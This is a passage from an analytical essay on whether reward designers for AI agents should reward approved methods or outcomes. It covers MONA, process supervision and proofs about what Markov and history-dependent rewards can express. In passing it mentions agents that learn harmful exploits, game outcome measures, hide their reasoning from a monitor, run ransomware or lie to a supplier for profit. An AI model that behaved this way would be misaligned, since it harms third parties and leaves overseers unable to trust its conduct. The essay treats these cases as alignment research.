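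Every proposal to reward means raises the question of whether it breaks the textbook rule, which is to reward what the agent should achieve, not how. A designer with the usual goal does break the rule, because approved steps are not what the designer ultimately wants. The designer might do so to give up some performance for assurance that the agent is doing no harm. Or the designer might regard approval as better evidence of success than an outcome measure that an agent can corrupt, in which case nothing of value need be lost. But a designer might also have a different goal, which is to get the work done in an acceptable or understandable way. Rewarding approved steps then follows the rule, because the method is part of what the agent should achieve.

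### Giving up brilliant plans

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions have good consequences. They place it on a "Pareto frontier", where getting more of one means accepting less of the other. In their post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that they give up incomprehensible plans that "happen to be really good", and that this is probably worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems. Farquhar hopes, though he calls it a gamble, that people will unite behind a "satisficing" design, one that is good enough rather than as powerful as possible, if they are confident of still getting the nice things they want.

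The same post also says MONA is for designers who don't trust that optimising their reward function will produce the agent they want. The programming experiment is such a case, since the MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

Both descriptions can apply to the same method, depending on how likely harm is. Suppose an agent trained on results is worth 100 if it works as intended and −1,000 if it has learned a harmful exploit, while an agent trained on approval is reliably worth 60. If the chance of an exploit is 10%, the first agent is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average. The agent trained on approval is then the better choice, even though the other agent would have done better nine times out of ten. If the chance is 1%, the first agent is worth 89 on average, and a designer who chooses approval gives up 29 on average for assurance. The two agents are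 worth the same on average when the chance is about 3.6%. Nobody can estimate this probability precisely for a future system, so designers may not know whether they are making a sacrifice.

### Approval as better evidence

Ought relies mainly on the evidence argument. Its two main reasons for supervising process are that results come late and that agents can game measures. Both concern what the overseer can find out.

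One of its examples is how archaeologists date the first stone tools. They estimate the age of the sediment layer around the tools from iron-bearing minerals, which record the Earth's past magnetic polarity. Nobody can check the estimate against the true date, so confidence in it has to come from the reasoning. But the archaeologists don't value this method for its own sake, and would presumably switch if someone found a more accurate one.

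Ought argues for AI systems with understandable components as a way to keep systems safe, though someone could also want them for their own sake.

Uesato and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that is also about evidence, which is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists. But they point out that people in many fields want understandable reasoning for its own sake. In teaching, an answer without a clear explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. The explanation is part of what the student wants from a tutor, so rewarding good steps directly rewards something the student wants.

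### Imagining a perfect measure

A thought experiment can distinguish a different goal from the other two motives for rewarding approved means. Suppose the designer had a measure of the result that was available in time for training and that no agent could tamper with. It counts every consequence the designer cares about, including harm to other people, but ignores how the agent brought those consequences about. If the designer would still reward the means, then the designer wants the method itself. Otherwise, the designer was using approval as evidence about the result or giving up performance for assurance.

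The loan officer's case is close to the thought experiment. The agent could not change the labels, and nationality predicted them perfectly, so using nationality would still have improved the agent's score under a better measure of loan performance. A lender who still objects to using it has a different goal, and loses nothing by the fair agent's lower score. This is an inference, since Farquhar and colleagues present the task as a model of agents that hide their reasoning from a monitor. A lender might instead forbid the use of nationality only because its past records are unreliable, and a perfect measure would remove that reason.

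A proof checker is a nearly perfect measure of a theorem prover's success once people have checked the theorem's statement. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true then has no reason to reward approved steps, except to help the agent learn. But a mathematician who wants to know why it is true would still reward a proof that people can follow.

The business agent is a mixed case. In the ransomware example, the agent is rewarded for profit, and its owner would object to the attacks even if the accounts recorded the money accurately. A complete measure would also count the victims' losses, which would address most of the objection without anyone judging the agent's steps. But if the agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, and the supplier gives a discount it would gladly have given anyway, nobody is worse off. If the owner still objects, they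 want honest dealing for its own sake. Otherwise, they were rewarding honesty to prevent harms that the accounts might miss.

| Task | Would the designer still reward the means? | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on loans without using nationality | Yes, if the objection is to unequal treatment | A different goal |
| Proving a theorem | No, if only its truth matters | Approval was evidence or assurance |
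| Running a business | Partly: harm to others moves into the result, but some rules about conduct may remain | A mixture |

If approval is a substitute for a reliable measure, the designer should relax the restrictions when such a measure becomes available, but a lender who objects to unequal treatment has no such reason to relax them.

### Can a reward describe acceptable behaviour?

If the method is part of the goal, following the textbook rule means writing the method into the reward. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that this should be possible, since it holds that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined whether a reward can express an instruction to act in any one of several acceptable ways. They considered Markov rewards, which depend on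 the current situation and action (and sometimes the next situation) but not on anything earlier. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives every policy in the set the highest possible total and every other policy less.

In their simplest interesting example, an agent faces two situations and must choose a different action in each. If we swap the names of the actions in one situation, this becomes a rule about equal treatment. Suppose an agent decides on two loan applications in turn, one from a Welsh applicant and one from an English applicant with identical finances, and must accept both or reject both. Let w₁ and w₀ be the rewards for accepting and rejecting the Welsh applicant, and e₁ and e₀ the rewards for accepting and rejecting the English one.

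| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | w₁ + e₁ | Yes |
| Reject both | w₀ + e₀ | Yes |
| Accept only the Welsh applicant | w₁ + e₀ | No |
| Accept only the English applicant | w₀ + e₁ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to w₁ + w₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. This is because the reward scores each decision separately, while equal treatment depends on how the two decisions compare.

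Abel and colleagues also tried a looser standard, where acceptable policies may earn different totals as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This helps with some rules, such as requiring an agent to carry out at least one of two checks. A reward of 1 per check gives every acceptable policy at least 1 and the unacceptable policy 0. The looser standard doesn't help with equal treatment, because the argument from the totals still applies.

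Ngo's method of turning approval scores into rewards does not solve this problem. An overseer who scores each decision without looking at the others cannot single out equal treatment either, so the method has no suitable score to convert.

A designer could settle for making one acceptable policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that any policy that makes one fixed choice in each situation is optimal under some reward. For example, a reward of 1 for each acceptance makes accepting both applicants the best policy, with a total of 2. But each discriminating policy gets 1 and rejecting both applicants gets 0, so this reward ranks an acceptable policy last. Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because agents in complex settings rarely learn the best one.

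Markov rewards can still express many rules about means. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. They tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance that each move slips sideways. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones that make only safe moves beside the fire and rely on slips to make progress. An agent quickly learned one of these policies with the designed reward, but learned slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. In other tests on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the policies within them became less alike.

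### What memory changes

The designer can solve the lender's problem by letting the reward depend on the previous decision. The reward is 1 when the second decision matches the first and 0 otherwise, so both acceptable policies earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this, the reward machine, which keeps just enough memory for standard training algorithms to work. In its example, an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, but gets nothing if it acts in the wrong order or steps on a trap.

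Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more general result. They treat a goal as a preference among histories, where each history records everything the agent observed and did. Someone can therefore prefer one history to another because of the means. If the preferences satisfy four standard conditions of rational choice, each history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a new step is

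r = u(h with the new step added) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards over a whole attempt is the utility of the complete history, apart from a fixed starting value. A reward with full memory can therefore express any preference about means that meets the conditions. The textbook rule is advice about choosing a good reward, not a mathematical requirement. But this reward may need a perfect record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a real agent or observer might not be able to handle one.

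Human overseers already have some memory. Shah says in the discussion under the MONA post that the overseer of a computer-using agent sees the history of the attempt. So approval can depend on earlier steps without lengthening the optimisation horizon. In the lending example, the matching bonus would reinforce only the second decision.

Even unlimited memory can't show what an agent would have done in a situation it never met. A lender's agent that would reject every English applicant, but sees only Welsh ones, may leave the same record as a fair agent. Two policies that produce the same histories are equally good under the definition Bowling and colleagues use. A designer who cares about the difference has to look beyond the record, for example by swapping the nationality on test applications. The designer could also hide nationality from whoever makes the decision, as the summary in the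 loan experiment was meant to do.

### When a limit becomes a price

Some limits on conduct break the conditions of rational choice, so no reward can express them even with full memory. Suppose a business agent should earn as much as possible with at most one expected rule violation a year. Plan A earns 5 with one violation, and plan B earns 10 with two. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit.

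Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its plan or does nothing. On average, A earns 2.5 with half a violation and B earns 5 with one. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. But a reward that ranks A above B must still rank A higher when both plans have the same chance of being replaced by doing nothing. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate the independence condition.

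Skalse and Abate prove a related result for Markov rewards. If a single reward can correctly rank policies by several objectives, then a sum of those objectives with fixed weights can too. The weights determine how much of one objective the agent will give up for another. If the penalty for a violation equals 6 units of profit, the agent will commit one to earn 7. A larger penalty raises the profit needed to justify a violation, but the agent will still accept a small enough chance of one for some gain. An owner who wanted a limit but wrote it as a penalty has turned a different goal into a trade-off. A fixed limit requires another mechanism, such as a training method that handles constraints separately or software that blocks the action.

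### Where each proposal fits

Few of the people discussed so far say outright which of these motives they have. The table separates what they state from what their arguments imply.

| Position | Best description | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, on MONA | Trade-off, with approval as better evidence where the reward is untrustworthy | Both stated |
| Ought, on supervising process | Evidence | Stated |
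| Uesato and colleagues, on mathematics and teaching | Evidence in general, a different goal where people need the explanation | Both stated |
| Lightman and colleagues, on step-trained scorers | Evidence: the scorers chose more right answers | Stated |
| Christiano, on approval-directed agents | Trade-off: he accepts that the overseer's ability limits the agent | Inferred |
| Karnofsky, on audited steps | Trade-off: he wants to avoid reinforcing covert harm | Inferred |
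| Cohen and colleagues, on staying close to a demonstrator | Trade-off: they expect a limit on superhuman ability | Inferred |
| Li and Shi, on penalties for bad actions | A different goal: a call outside business hours is wrong even if it succeeds | Inferred |

Silver and Sutton, who defend outcome rewards, would change the reward when people object to what an agent is doing. This answers the evidence argument if people notice the problem in time. It could also accommodate a different goal, since people could object to unequal treatment as readily as to too many paperclips. But the revised reward would then have to cover the agent's conduct as well as its results.

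The safety proposals mostly rest on evidence and trade-offs, but some of their most persuasive examples involve conduct that people would reject anyway. Readers can easily agree that a lender loses nothing by ignoring nationality. But a laboratory that refuses a particle accelerator design because no one understands it gives up something it wanted if the design would have worked safely.
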